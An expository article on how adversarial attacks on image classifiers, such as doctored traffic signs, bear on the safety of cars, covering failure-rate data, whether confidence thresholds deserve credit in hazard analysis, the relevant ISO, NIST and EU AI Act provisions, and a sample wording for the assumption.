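A 2023 survey compared the failure rates of defended classifiers with those that safety engineers demand of other equipment. It ran eight attacks, on 100 images each, against a range of defences for two small image classifiers, using hundreds of combinations of attack and defence settings. The failure rate was the number of misclassified images divided by the processing time in seconds. The safety limits were $10^{-9}$ failures per second where lives are at stake and $10^{-6}$ where there is any risk of harm.

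None of the tested defences met these limits. Under attack, the classifiers failed up to roughly 0.1 times per second on handwritten digits and 100 times per second on CIFAR-10, which is 8 to 11 orders of magnitude more often than a life-critical function allows. A confidence threshold of 0.5 was among the few defences that helped, but only slightly. Every defence made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images.

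The comparison is rougher than it appears. It calculates the failure rate from processing time, so the same network gets a worse rate on a faster computer, as the survey points out. It also assumes that every image is attacked, whereas a car on the road meets few attacked signs or none. Finally, it leaves out separate detectors on the view that each component must meet the limit alone, although engineers commonly divide a limit among several independent safeguards.

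A confidence threshold still can't be the only safeguard for a life-critical function, with or without an attacker, though how much it may contribute remains an open question. Suppose the car reads one sign every ten seconds and an attacked sign fools it 80% of the time. To stay within $10^{-9}$ failures per second, at most one sign in 80 million may be attacked, even if the car never misreads anything else. Without an attacker, the same limit allows one misreading to pass the threshold per 100 million signs, and supporting a claim that the car meets this limit would take about 300 million test readings without a mistake.

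### How much credit to give

A strict analyst would give the confidence threshold no credit wherever attackers can reach the input. The attacker chooses the input after the designers fix the threshold, so past performance doesn't show how well it will work under attack. One alteration defeats both the classifier and the confidence check, and nobody has a sound way to estimate how often people will try. The policy is also easy to apply and hard to argue away under commercial pressure. Under it, designers can keep the threshold to catch ordinary mistakes, but they can't use it to justify a cheaper radar.

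This policy requires the other safeguards to be strong enough for all misreadings, although most misreadings probably have nothing to do with attackers. In the example at the start, the safeguards could fail at most once in 3,000 misreadings instead of once in 240. Anyone can reach a road sign, so in practice the policy rules out credit for confidence from any camera that looks outdoors.

Other engineers would let a hazard analysis take credit for confidence within a stated and tested threat model. They point out that every safeguard is judged within limits. A bridge, for example, is considered safe for its design load even though a heavier truck is conceivable. Dong and colleagues take a similar view of learned components, arguing that it is enough to show a probability below a required limit. Stating the threat model also gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

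The bridge comparison fails in one respect because an attacker, unlike a truck, searches for the weakest point. Specifying a limit of 8/255 in a document won't stop an attacker from using an effective sticker. Tramèr's check of published detectors also suggested that the tests behind such claims have often been too weak. Credit of this kind seems justified where something outside the document limits the attacker, as it limits the fraudster's transactions, and where testers with full knowledge of the particular system tried to break it.

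The remaining option is to keep attacks out of the hazard analysis and leave them to security specialists. Hazard analysis uses frequencies, and an invented frequency for attacks would make otherwise sound figures unreliable. Security specialists instead assess how difficult an attack is and who would gain from it. They follow new attack methods as they appear and can react within days, whereas a company may not reopen a hazard analysis for years.

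The security and safety teams can each believe the other has dealt with the doctored sign. The security team sees no break-in, and the safety team considers a deliberate act outside its responsibility. The analysts then continue to give the confidence threshold full credit in the hazard analysis because nobody has told them otherwise.

Separation works better if the two teams have to exchange one list. The security team lists every attack that can produce a confident misreading. For each attack, the safety team gives the threshold no credit and shows which other safeguard covers the same hazard. For ordinary mistakes, the threshold keeps the credit that test data supports. This approach gives up less than the strict policy because the analysts keep all the credit they measured, and nobody has to guess the attacker's budget.

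### What standards and the law require

The standards for road vehicles divide the subject much as the third group of engineers would. ISO 21448, in its 2022 edition, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun, and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers cybersecurity. Analysts who follow it identify what an attacker might target, trace the paths of attack, and rate the harm and the feasibility, which they can judge by the time, expertise and equipment needed. They can list a doctored sign as a threat, but the method is general and doesn't single out classifier inputs.

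ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends road vehicle safety standards to AI. It covers what it calls output insufficiencies, and a wrong answer given with 0.97 confidence fits that description well. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning, the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, and the attacker's aim, which may be to break availability, integrity or privacy. In those terms, a confident misclassification violates integrity, and overloading the fallback attacks availability. None of these four texts sets a level of calibration that a system must maintain under attack.

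European law comes closer to a requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Their protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Robustness may be achieved through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't mention confidence or calibration.

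The clause on adversarial inputs may not cover an attack that only lowers the confidence of correct answers, because such an attack causes no "mistake" in the everyday sense. The broader duty probably does cover it, because a confidence score is an output. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that should supply their details.

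The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) puts credit decisions under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one, and attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that weren't ready. A lender's model would come under Article 15 about eight months before a classifier in a medical scanner.

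Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply to a car's sign reader only indirectly. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that vehicles belong to a group of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply, and Article 15 isn't one of them. But the European Commission's *Article 109* adds a sentence to the vehicle safety regulation that obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. How much of Article 15 a carmaker must meet will depend on those rules.

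### A wording for the assumption

A hazard analysis that relies on confidence should state that reliance in a form that somebody can check and withdraw. The wording below is for the traffic-sign system and uses invented results. Two mistakes among 6,300 accepted signs are just few enough to support a rate of one in 1,000, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The monthly check allows for chance variation. At a true rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain eight or more mistakes in only about one month in 80, but at five times that rate it would contain that many nearly every month.

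> This analysis assumes that the traffic-sign classifier, version 4.2, misreads at most one in 1,000 of the signs that it accepts at a confidence of 0.95 or more. The assumption covers signs on public roads in Germany, by day and by night, seen through the standard front camera, provided nobody has altered, placed or selected them to mislead the car. For all other signs the analysis relies on the stored map and the radar instead of the threshold, and the security analysis lists the attacks against which each of them has been tested. The evidence is a road test in which the classifier accepted its readings of 6,300 different signs and misread two. Nobody had used these signs to train the classifier, to recalibrate it or to choose the threshold. A separate test with drivers found that the fallback is safe in dense traffic at up to two activations per hour. The assumption lapses if anyone changes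 the network, the camera, the recalibration or the threshold; if a monthly check of 3,000 randomly chosen accepted readings finds eight or more mistakes; if the fallback exceeds two activations per hour across the fleet, or its rate at any one location doubles within a week; or if the security team learns of an attack that produces confident misreadings on the road. The car may then act on a sign only if the map confirms it, until the safety manager has approved new evidence.
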